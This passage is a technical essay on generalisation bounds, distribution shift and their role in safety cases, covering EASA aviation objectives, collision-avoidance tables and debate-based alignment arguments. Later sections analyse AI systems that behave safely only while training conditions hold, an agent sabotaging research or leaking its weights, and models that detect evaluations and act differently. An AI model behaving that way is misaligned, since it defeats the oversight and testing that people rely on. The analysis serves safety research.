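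Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, remove this restriction. They sort every pair of predicted and correct answers into M types, some of which can be types of correct answer. Let r_n list the share of training examples of each type and r the corresponding probabilities on fresh data, both averaged over the randomised network ρ. With probability at least 1 − α, every ρ satisfies

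kl(r_n‖r) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ/α)) / n

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists, and ξ is a number that depends only on n and M. Adams and colleagues also prove that the divergence for any single type is no larger than the divergence for the whole list. The inequality therefore gives an upper and a lower limit for every type, and it limits every weighted sum at the same confidence level. If people later decide that one type of error is worse, they can change the weights without retraining or needing a new bound.

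Suppose there are 50,000 examples, three types of error and a KL divergence of 500 between posterior and prior. The right side of the bound is about 0.0103 at 95% confidence. A type of error that occurs on 2% of the training examples then has a probability between about 0.6% and 4.7%, and a type that never occurs in training could still have a probability of 1%. If the prior comes from separate data and the KL divergence is zero, that 1% upper limit falls to 0.028%, but counting 50,000 error-free tests gives a tighter limit of 0.006%.

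Bounding each type of error separately keeps a low average from hiding a frequent dangerous error, but it doesn't make a rare error easier to rule out. The error types depend on answers, not on inputs, but a designer could also bound errors in a region of inputs by adding a note to each label that records whether the scan lies in that region.

### When the distribution changes

Now let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution the robot meets in use. Write R_P and R_Q for the same model's expected loss under each. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the change in expected loss is a sum over all examples z, each a scan with its correct command:

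R_Q − R_P = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) · ℓ(z)

This sum is largest when the loss is 1 on every example that is likelier under Q and 0 on all others, and its value is then TV(P, Q). Exchanging P and Q gives the other direction, so

R_P − TV(P, Q) ≤ R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q)

A second bound uses the density ratio. Let w be a number such that no example is more than w times likelier under Q than under P. Each example then contributes at most w times as much to R_Q as to R_P, which gives

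R_Q ≤ w · R_P

Similarly, if no example is more than v times likelier under P than under Q, then R_Q ≥ R_P / v.

Suppose hallways make up 10% of scans in training and 30% in use, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.2 and w is 3. If R_P = 0.02, the total variation bound limits R_Q to 0.22 and the density ratio bound limits it to 0.06. The density ratio bound cannot be improved here, because the robot might make all its errors in hallways, on a fifth of the scans there, which would make R_Q exactly 0.06. Scans from elsewhere fall from 90% to 70%, so v is about 1.29 and R_Q is at least about 0.0156. The total variation bound can be tighter when the starting loss is higher. For R_P = 0.15, it gives 0.35, while the density ratio bound gives 0.45.

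The bound for a rare region is a special case. If Q is P restricted to the region S, examples in S become 1/p times as likely, so w = 1/p and R_Q is at most R_P / p.

Both bounds fail when Q includes inputs that P never produces. In that case no finite w exists, and TV(P, Q) is at least the probability that Q gives to the new inputs. If every scan in a glass building is new, TV(P, Q) is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any loss. More data from P would not help, because none of it would show what the network does with such scans or what it should do.

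With many readings per scan, even a slight change can make the total variation distance almost 1. Suppose each of the robot's 541 readings has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and a replacement scanner reads 1 centimetre too far in every direction. For scans of a fixed scene, TV(P, Q) is then within one hundred-millionth of 1, because averaging the 541 readings reveals the offset. The network might steer just as well with either scanner, but the bound must hold for every possible network, including one that fails exactly when the offset is present.

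Other measures of distance do not avoid the problem. Aminian, Masiha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions*, measure the mismatch between training and test data with versions of the Jensen–Shannon and Rényi divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of P and Q from an even mixture of the two, and it is always finite. For a loss between 0 and 1, their general method gives

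|R_Q − R_P| ≤ √(2 · JSD(P, Q))

In the hallway example, the right side is 0.25, a slightly looser bound than the total variation distance gives. When P and Q do not overlap, the divergence is ln 2 and the right side is 1.18, which is finite but vacuous.

### Bounds that use unlabelled data

An engineer can often record scans in the new building before anyone has labelled them. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that uses such unlabelled data. It also considers only the models in the class, instead of every conceivable way of making errors.

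Under 0-1 loss, let D_P(f, g) be the probability that models f and g give different answers to an input from P, and define D_Q(f, g) in the same way. Let d be the largest value of |D_Q(f, g) − D_P(f, g)| over all pairs of models in the class. Let κ be the smallest value of R_P(g) + R_Q(g) that any single model g in the class can reach. Then every f in the class satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d + κ

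To prove the bound, let g be the model that reaches κ. Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(g) + D_Q(f, g). By the definition of d, D_Q(f, g) is at most D_P(f, g) + d. Whenever f and g disagree on an input from P, at least one of them is wrong, so D_P(f, g) ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Labelled examples from P are enough to estimate R_P(f), and unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate d, but measuring κ requires labels from Q. With R_P(f) = 0.05 and d = 0.10, the bound is 0.21 if κ is 0.06 and 0.95 if κ is 0.80. The unlabelled scans are not enough to determine which value of κ is correct.

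For neural networks, d is usually the larger problem. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the bound is always vacuous if models in the class can perfectly separate the old inputs from the new ones. Two models can then agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, which makes d equal to 1. An estimate of d from samples can equal 1 even when P and Q are identical, because a class that can fit random labels contains two models that agree on all of one sample and disagree on all of the other.

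Every method needs some assumptions. Suppose the robot gives yes-or-no answers, all scans in the new building are unlike the old ones, and the class contains two rules that agree in the old building and give opposite answers in the new one. The labelled scans from the old building and the unlabelled scans from the new one are the same whichever rule is correct. Any network's error rates on the new scans under the two rules add up to 1, so under one of the rules it errs on at least half of those scans. Here κ is zero, because the correct rule is in the class, but d is 1.

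A small d is not enough either. Suppose the class contains only "always yes" and "always no". These models disagree on every input under any distribution, so d is 0. If the correct answer is always yes in the old building and always no in the new one, the error rate of "always yes" rises from 0 to 1. The bound still holds, because κ is 1. Ben-David and other colleagues proved more generally in 2010 that, even when the labelling rule does not change, neither a small d nor a small κ is enough on its own to guarantee successful learning.

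### Searching for a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg obtain a more useful bound by considering only the network f that the engineer wants to deploy. Let y* be the correct labelling rule. Since an error is a disagreement with y*,

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + D_Q(f, y*) − D_P(f, y*)

The difference on the right is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second model g, the "critic", to agree with f on inputs from P and disagree with it on inputs from Q. They assume that the difference for the correct rule is no larger than the difference for the critic. With n_P labelled examples from P and n_Q unlabelled inputs from Q, the bound is then

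R_Q(f) ≤ R̂_P(f) + D̂_Q(f, g) − D̂_P(f, g) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/α) / (2 · n_P · n_Q))

with probability at least 1 − α, where the hats mark averages over the samples. The examples from P must be held out. With 10,000 of each kind and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.027. If the network errs on 5% of the held-out scans, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old scans and 20% of new ones, the bound is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.027, or about 26%.

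The critics are linear classifiers that use the network's own features or output scores as inputs. They must be restricted because an unrestricted critic could disagree with f on exactly those inputs that are more likely under Q, which would bring back the total variation distance. The method gives a better bound only if the correct rule is not much more complicated than the critics. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this assumption on grounds of simplicity. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the old labels implies a low error on the new data, a low error is more likely than a very complex correct rule. They also point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. It is therefore no weaker than what the engineer wants to prove, but it is easier to examine.

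Rosenfeld and Garg report that in their tests on image datasets, the bound held "effectively 100% of the time" and stayed informative even when accuracy fell by 70%. The few violations all involved one type of learned representation. Earlier methods, which estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without giving a bound, did well on average but usually overestimated it, especially for large shifts.

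This success rate is for the shifts in those benchmarks and may not hold for others. Suppose an operator swaps the meanings of the robot's "enable" and "disable" gestures. The images look the same as before, so no critic can agree with the network on the old images and disagree with it on the new ones. The bound therefore stays close to the old error rate, even though the network now misreads nearly every such gesture.

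The bound also depends on how well the search for a critic works. Training the critic requires a smooth substitute for the count of disagreements. If the substitute leads to the wrong critic, the bound may be too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the existing substitutes, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and unrestricted critics.

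The size of the fault in Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute depends on the number of classes, K. The best unrestricted critic disagrees with f wherever an input is more likely under Q than under P. The critic that minimises the substitute disagrees only where the input is more than 2(K − 1)/K times as likely under Q. For two classes this factor is 1, which matches the best critic, but for the robot's seven commands it is about 1.71. Suppose hallways make up 40% of scans in the old building and 60% in the new one, a ratio of 1.5. The best critic disagrees with the network only in hallways, which gives a difference of 0.20. Because 1.5 is below 1.71, the critic that minimises the substitute agrees with the network everywhere and gives a difference of 0.

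Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss without this fault. In almost 80% of their test scenarios, it gave a larger difference than earlier losses, which makes the bound safer but looser. They report that Mishra and Liu (2025) obtained tighter bounds by discounting disagreement where the two distributions overlap, and they prove that this version is also inconsistent. The guarantee for Marchant and colleagues' loss covers unrestricted critics, but not the linear ones that make the bound useful. They describe guarantees for restricted classes of complex models as an open problem. They also assume that the labelling rule stays the same, so their loss would not detect the swapped gestures.

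### Equal training loss and different behaviour

Two networks can give the same answer to every input that P produces and opposite answers to every other input. They have the same training loss, held-out loss and expected loss R, so no bound on R can distinguish them.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) treat this as a central difficulty for AI alignment, which they define as making a system try to do what a human wants. Many different solutions can often achieve low loss on the same training data, and they can work differently internally and so generalise differently. They conclude that ordinary testing is not enough for widely deployed general systems, and that researchers need to understand how data shape a model's internal structure. They acknowledge the view that trial and error has worked so far, but respond that steam engines also began with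 tinkering and needed thermodynamics once engineers ran them at extreme pressures.

Training may even prefer a solution with a slightly higher loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. Let U be a group of weight settings around a simple but misaligned solution, and V a group around a complex but aligned one. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds of U against V is approximately

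(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) · n + (c_V − c_U) · ln n

where ℓ is the average loss of each solution and c measures its complexity. Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its complexity is lower by 10. The odds then favour the simple solution until n reaches about 117,000. Separate Hoeffding bounds on the two losses could not tell the solutions apart at that point, because for a loss between 0 and 1 the slack is still 0.0036.

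This result concerns Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. However, the paper cites an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple solution that generalised and later settled on a complex one that had memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore also help generalisation.

Ebtekar and colleagues sharpen the objection by inventing the word "saferous". Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment. Behaviour is saferous if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every example of safe behaviour in training is also an example of saferous behaviour, so the data fit a safe model and a dangerous one equally well. They suggest that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) can be seen as changing such a condition.

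Testing on inputs from P can expose the difference only if E sometimes fails under P. If it fails on one input in 10,000, about 30,000 independent tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

Relying on the data alone is hopeless because too many rules fit it. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves. After seeing that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, one would expect 0 to give 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they are equally divided among the 19 possible answers for 0. One such function, the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19, gives 9 for 0.

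A generalisation bound gives no reason to prefer the rule "x gives x" to the cubic rule. The first belongs to a class of 361 straight-line functions and the second to another class of 361 functions, so the union bound gives both classes the same slack. Past experience doesn't supply a reason either, because "simple rules worked on earlier problems" is itself an observation that we have to extend to the next problem.

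### What an assumption has to supply

The usual reply is that "safe" is a simpler rule than "saferous", because describing "saferous" requires describing both "safe" and E. If a prior halves a rule's weight for each additional bit, and E takes 20 bits to describe, then "saferous" is about a million times less likely than "safe" under that prior.

But simplicity depends on the language of description, so Ebtekar and colleagues prefer rules that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them from the information already at hand. They prove that an ideal predictor with this preference does almost as well in cross-entropy as any method people could build. They do not claim that its predictions must be right, because the world may not follow an accessible rule. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute, and they regard the evidence that neural networks resemble it as preliminary.

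Even a strong preference for simplicity might not favour safety. The comparison with "saferous" assumes that training has already found a complete rule for safe behaviour and that E is added to it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that such a rule may involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, so a cruder rule that fits most of the training examples could be shorter. The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that a bias towards simplicity does more to keep a model acting intelligently outside its training data than to keep it acting in line with human values.

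Assuming that a model's predictions add up in the same way as the correct answers can justify a bound on new inputs. *A Practical Theory of Generalization in Selectivity Learning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict what share of a database table's records a query will select. In one example, a model gives three data points, A, B and C, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It predicts a share by adding the weights of the points that a query selects, so it predicts 1 for all three, 0.5 for A and B, and 0.7 for A and C. Its prediction for B and C must then be 2 × 1 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. The correct shares must satisfy the same equation. If the model's first three predictions are each wrong by at most 0.01, the fourth is wrong by at most 0.04, even if the training data never included that query.

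Wu and colleagues prove that if such a model has an expected error of ε on queries from the training distribution, its error on a different distribution is at most a constant times √ε, under certain conditions on both distributions. Assuming additivity works because the correct answers are themselves additive, which links old queries to new ones, and because the designer can build additivity into the model. Nobody has a comparable law for deriving the safe action in a new situation from safe actions in old ones.

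A different kind of assumption concerns which models training is likely to produce. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) groups possible predictors into bands by the value of their training objective and asks what share of each band is dangerous before training starts. It argues that if training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, then training does not directly favor the rare dangerous predictors.

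The density-ratio bound gives this argument a numerical form, with predictors in place of scans. Suppose one in a billion of the predictors in a band is dangerous, and training makes no predictor in that band more than w times as likely as it was before training. If training ends in that band, the chance that the resulting predictor is dangerous is at most w in a billion. Both numbers need evidence other than the training loss, because the loss is nearly the same for every predictor in the band.

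## Generalisation bounds in certification and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An upper bound on expected loss can supply one step of it:

failure rate in use ≤ measured loss + slack + allowance for differences between the data and use

The first term comes from counting errors and the second from a theorem. The third depends on how closely the conditions of use resemble the data. Leaving it out of a safety case amounts to assuming it is zero.

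In Pai's example of a no-entry-sign detector, the error rate must not exceed 0.124 per image, and Pai asks for at most 0.1 on test data. The remaining 0.024 has to cover both sampling error and any difference between the distributions of test images and real ones. With no allowance for such a difference, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,601 independent test images for 95% confidence. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01, it requires 7,643. If the distance is 0.024 or more, no number of images is enough.

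### The European aviation agency's objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out what it expects of machine learning in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 (EASA, 2024), published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its objectives are not yet binding, and EASA says they are not definitive guidance.

Objective LM-04 asks the applicant, the company seeking approval, to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The accompanying text defines the generalisation gap G as the absolute difference between the training error and the "expected operational error". The applicant states a tolerance ε and a probability δ such that

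P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of the training set. G is |R − R_n| in the notation used so far, so a bound in this form works in both directions, although an approval needs only the upper one. By calling R the operational error, EASA also builds in the assumption that operations have the same distribution as the data.

As an example, EASA gives a bound based on the VC dimension h:

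G < √((h · ln(2n/h) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

EASA's formula has smaller constants than the VC bound in the tutorial by Bousquet and colleagues. For a linear classifier that uses all 541 laser readings, with 2,705 examples and 95% confidence, EASA's formula gives 0.68 and the tutorial's gives 2.3, which is vacuous. EASA gives the formula without a proof, so an applicant would have to cite a theorem for whichever version it used.

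For large models such as neural networks, EASA considers upper bounds "often too large" unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. It draws this conclusion from a 2020 report it wrote with the company Daedalean. It doesn't rule out sharper bounds in future and mentions compression as one way to get them. For now, applicants can use bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on model complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training set.

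A test-phase bound also limits the gap. The robot's standard scan network had a training error of 1.2% and erred on 15.3% of 570 validation scans. If those scans were independent and nobody had used them to choose the network, its gap would be at most 0.141 + 0.051, or about 0.19, with 95% confidence. LM-04 sets no maximum for ε, so 0.19 would count as a quantified bound. Whether it is acceptable is decided in the safety assessment, which receives the test results under objective LM-09.

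Issue 02 separates what an applicant states before training from what it shows afterwards. LM-04 belongs to the preparations for training. Under LM-14, which comes after training, the applicant verifies the anticipated bounds on the test data. An applicant can state a VC bound in advance because it depends only on the class of models and the number of examples. The slack of a planned test is also known in advance. A compression or PAC-Bayes bound depends on the trained network, so its final value can be computed only after training. The later check is useful only if the bound is tight enough for test results to contradict it. No test result could contradict a bound of 2.3, but if an applicant anticipates a gap of at most 0.05 and thousands of test images show a gap of 0.10, something is wrong with the bound or the data.

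Objective LM-11 is to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, including the effect of replacing data points. The definition of uniform stability uses the same change, but testing a few replacements cannot establish the constant γ needed for a stability bound. If one replacement changes a loss by 0.02, γ is at least 0.02, but an untested replacement might change the loss by much more.

### Evidence that the data resemble use

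Under a separate objective, DM-07, EASA wants the data sampled independently and from the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, it suggests standard statistical tests that compare two distributions. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. One of its suggestions is a discriminator, a program that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended distribution.

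EASA also requires that the test set of a safety-related system share no data point with the training or validation sets. This requirement is weaker than statistical independence, because successive video frames of one landing are different data points but nearly identical. With 600 frames from each of 100 landings, the slack at 95% confidence could be as large as 0.122, instead of the 0.005 it would be if all the frames were independent.

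The bound must also apply to the network deployed on the aircraft. Engineers often convert a trained network to simpler arithmetic so that it runs on aircraft hardware. If the converted network disagrees with the original on a fraction d of inputs, its expected error could be up to d higher. EASA therefore requires another evaluation on the test data after conversion. It also warns that returning to an earlier stage of development because of a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

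MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was a two-year research project to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out with European Union funding, according to EASA (2024), which managed the project. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem et al., 2024) describes trying several generalisation bounds on small models and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

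The bounds gave precise limits on the gap for moderately sized networks, which increased the team's confidence that test performance would persist, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so the team could not draw general conclusions from any one method. Galibert and colleagues warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same fault in two bounds, which grew while test error fell.

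The project made less progress on measuring how well data represent operations. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but none of the methods it tested isolated even a few of them, and all needed expert interpretation. An applicant may therefore be able to calculate the slack precisely but have only expert judgement for the allowance.

Galibert and colleagues also ask what 95% accuracy means and how the other 5%, the errors, are distributed. If lightning strikes cause 5% of all damage, a detector could meet their target of finding 95% of damage and still miss all the damage from lightning.

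EASA is now turning the concept papers into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and await responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

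In June 2026 EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. In advanced automation, EASA (2026) notes, a person may not be present during the operation. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to argue that the data resemble conditions in use, because a system's own actions change the inputs it receives. In a paper for an aviation conference in September, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask developers how they verify generalisation and how they will detect degraded performance and data drift after deployment. Such monitoring can show that the allowance for differences between the data and conditions in use was too small, but only once the system is in use.

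### Checking every point of a grid

A collision-avoidance system has so few inputs that engineers can avoid the sampling problem. ACAS X, a planned successor to the system that now warns pilots of nearby aircraft, chooses its advice from a precomputed table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Shrinking the horizontal table by a factor of about 180 still leaves more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space but gets some entries wrong.

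Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct those entries. They use two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and another that advises climbs and descents. The turning system's inputs include the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its relative heading, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. After training, they compare the network with the original table at every point of the input grid. A small lookup table stores the right answer for each point where the two disagree, and overrides the network there.

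In the best designs, the network alone was right at 97% or more of the points. The complete system, including corrections, was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. The network's accuracy matters only because it affects the system's size. If each correction takes as much space as an entry in the original table, storing corrections for 3% of the entries limits the reduction to a factor of about 33. Larger reductions require a more accurate network or more compact corrections.

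The combined system makes no errors on the grid, so its expected loss is zero under every distribution over grid points. This result requires no independent sample, and it still holds for rare encounters and when the frequency of each situation changes. An error rate of 3% would be far too high for collision avoidance, but the engineers know where each error is and can correct it.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Suppose the grid includes bearings of 10 and 12 degrees, and the network gives the right advice at both. It could still advise turning towards the other aircraft at 11 degrees. Rounding every input to the nearest grid point before consulting the system would prevent unchecked outputs, but the advice for 10 degrees would then also have to be safe at 10.9. "Right" advice here means advice that matches the original table, so the system reproduces any mistakes in that table.

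An earlier study of the same idea certified regions instead of points. It divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each box. Any box it could not verify was added to the lookup table. The study covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues check many more situations, but with a weaker guarantee for each.

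The method also depends on a complete table of correct answers and a grid small enough to search. The full specifications of ACAS X have up to ten thousand times as many states as the two simplified systems. The robot's laser scanner has far too many readings for such a grid, and nobody has a table of correct commands for it.

### Robots in new environments

A robot that has to work in many environments needs a bound that treats each environment as a training example. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) assume an unknown distribution over environments and draw training environments from it independently. They run the controller in each one and record a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The PAC-Bayes bound limits the expected loss in a new environment from the same distribution, averaged over a randomised choice of controller.

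Suppose the controller collides in 5% of 1,000 training environments and the KL divergence between posterior and prior is 10. The slack at 95% confidence is 0.093, so the probability of a collision in a new environment is at most 14.3%. A longer run in the same environment doesn't increase n, the number of training environments. With only ten environments, the slack would be at least 0.49 even if the KL divergence were zero.

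Sampling a thousand real buildings is rarely practical, but a simulator can generate thousands of independent environments. Majumdar and colleagues used simulation to train policies for obstacle avoidance and grasping, and flew a small drone through real obstacle courses. A bound from simulated environments applies to other environments from the same simulator. A safety case for real buildings needs a further allowance for the simulator's inaccuracies.

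### Continued training in a debate-based safety case

No simulator can generate independent examples of everything a general-purpose AI system will do in use. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) therefore relies on training that continues after deployment. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. During training, AI systems debate the agent's answers in front of a judge. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, so that honest answers win.

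Their argument has four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

Training performance directly supports the first claim. The case also requires guarantees that training explores enough of the agent's possible behaviour, because otherwise the agent might never try the answers that would have led it to a better strategy. The third claim extends the argument from training to deployment, and it depends on continuing the debate training on deployment tasks. The fourth allows for errors that occur before training corrects them. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a sketch because several of its steps are open research problems.

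With continued training, the argument no longer depends on the old training tasks resembling the new ones. Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 tasks, and the company then picks 1,000 of them at random for debate. The debates find errors in 2% of the sampled outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, at most 5.9% of all 10,000 outputs contain errors, with 95% confidence, provided that the debates catch every error in the outputs they examine. This bound holds whatever distribution the tasks came from, because the company chose the sample at random.

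This limits only the errors that the agent has already made. If the agent starts receiving a new kind of task, it could fail at every such task until training corrects this. If that takes 200 tasks, the deployment has to tolerate 200 errors. Research often can, since a colleague can repeat an experiment that gave a false result. But if an agent leaks its own weights, no later training can undo the damage. The fourth claim therefore restricts the argument to work in which no single error, or short run of errors, is catastrophic.

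EASA's test results apply to a fixed network, and under Issue 02 the agency will not accept applications that learn during operation at this stage. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, requires updates during operation, because they do not expect an earlier test to cover later tasks.

### The share of dangerous predictors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses a different uncertainty, about which model will result from training. The proposed system estimates the probability of a statement given a fixed dataset. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of specified harms compared with giving no answer. The system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its probability of causing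 harm exceeds a set level.

As described earlier, the argument groups predictors into bands of similar training loss and limits the share of each band that is dangerous. Its main assumptions are:

- The dataset separates facts from claims. Most text enters as "this person claimed x", so that the predictor learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. The paper sets requirements for this conversion but does not provide an algorithm.
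- Nobody has selected the observations in order to mislead the predictor.
- Training depends only on the fixed dataset and the prior. The consequences of deployed predictions never affect the weights or the choice of a later predictor.
- Dangerous predictors are rare in each band before training, because causing the harm requires many coordinated errors.
- Training does not happen to concentrate on the dangerous ones.

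The third assumption rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for outcomes in the world. It also rules out some ordinary business decisions. For example, a company that trained and deployed ten predictors, then kept the one that earned the most money, would be selecting a predictor for its consequences.

The fourth assumption depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose a predictor gets past the guardrail only if it underestimates harm on 40 different queries, and each underestimate has a probability of one in ten. The chance of all 40 is 10^(−40) if the errors are independent, but one in ten if a single flaw causes them all. The dataset offers some protection against a general flaw, because a predictor that underestimated every harm would also be wrong about recorded accidents, which would raise its training loss. A flaw confined to situations with no records would not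 raise the loss, so the argument holds only if such flaws are also rare.

The paper also redefines deployment performance. It measures harm by the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing the dataset, and it trains the predictor to match them. Generalisation then becomes an optimisation question about whether training brings the predictor close enough to the ideal reasoner. But the ideal reasoner can be wrong about the world. If nothing in the dataset would reveal a new hazard, even a perfectly trained predictor could let a harmful answer through.

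The guarantee does not cover misuse, or uncoordinated errors that result from too little data or computing power. EASA's bounds are mainly about these errors. A company could have strong evidence that its predictor has no hidden goal and still know little about how often it is wrong.

### Systems that can tell a test from real use

A held-out test supports a claim about how a system will behave in use only if test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. A system that can tell test inputs from real ones could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and raises the possibility that they can also detect training.

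We can use this ability to quantify the missing allowance. Suppose we mix equal numbers of test inputs and real ones, and the best possible detector classifies a fraction a of them correctly. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then exactly 2a − 1, which is 0.8 when a = 0.9. A system with a detector this accurate could answer correctly when it classified an input as a test and wrongly otherwise. If the detector were equally accurate on both kinds of input, the system would err on 10% of test inputs and 90% of real ones.

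A discriminator of the kind EASA suggests could find such differences, but its failure to find them is only weak evidence that none exist. An accuracy of 51%, barely above chance, shows only that the distance is at least 0.02. The distance could be much larger if the system under test detects differences that the discriminator misses.

This problem cannot arise for the collision-avoidance network on its grid. The network receives only a few measurements of each encounter, and the engineers have checked every combination. Any input that reveals whether the flight is real would have to be one of those measurements, so the check would already have covered all its values.

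Buhl and colleagues propose continuing training in deployment, so that good behaviour in an earlier test does not have to last without further training. This works best if the company randomly selects which outputs to examine after the agent has produced them. The agent then cannot detect which tasks will be examined, because nothing distinguishes them until the draw. If the company examines 5% of outputs and recognises every error it examines, 59 errors have less than a 5% chance of all escaping notice. If it recognises only 80% of the errors it examines, the number rises to 74. The deployment has to tolerate that many errors, and an agent that can fool the judge could make many more.

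The argument for the disinterested predictor allows the predictor to recognise deployment. This may be easy, because a query about events after the dataset's last date could not have come from the dataset. A predictor that underestimated harm only for later events could have the same training loss as a safe one. The paper responds by assuming that such predictors are rare and that training does not favour them. Testing on queries about earlier events cannot confirm this assumption, so the evidence has to come from how training works and what kinds of predictor it tends to produce.
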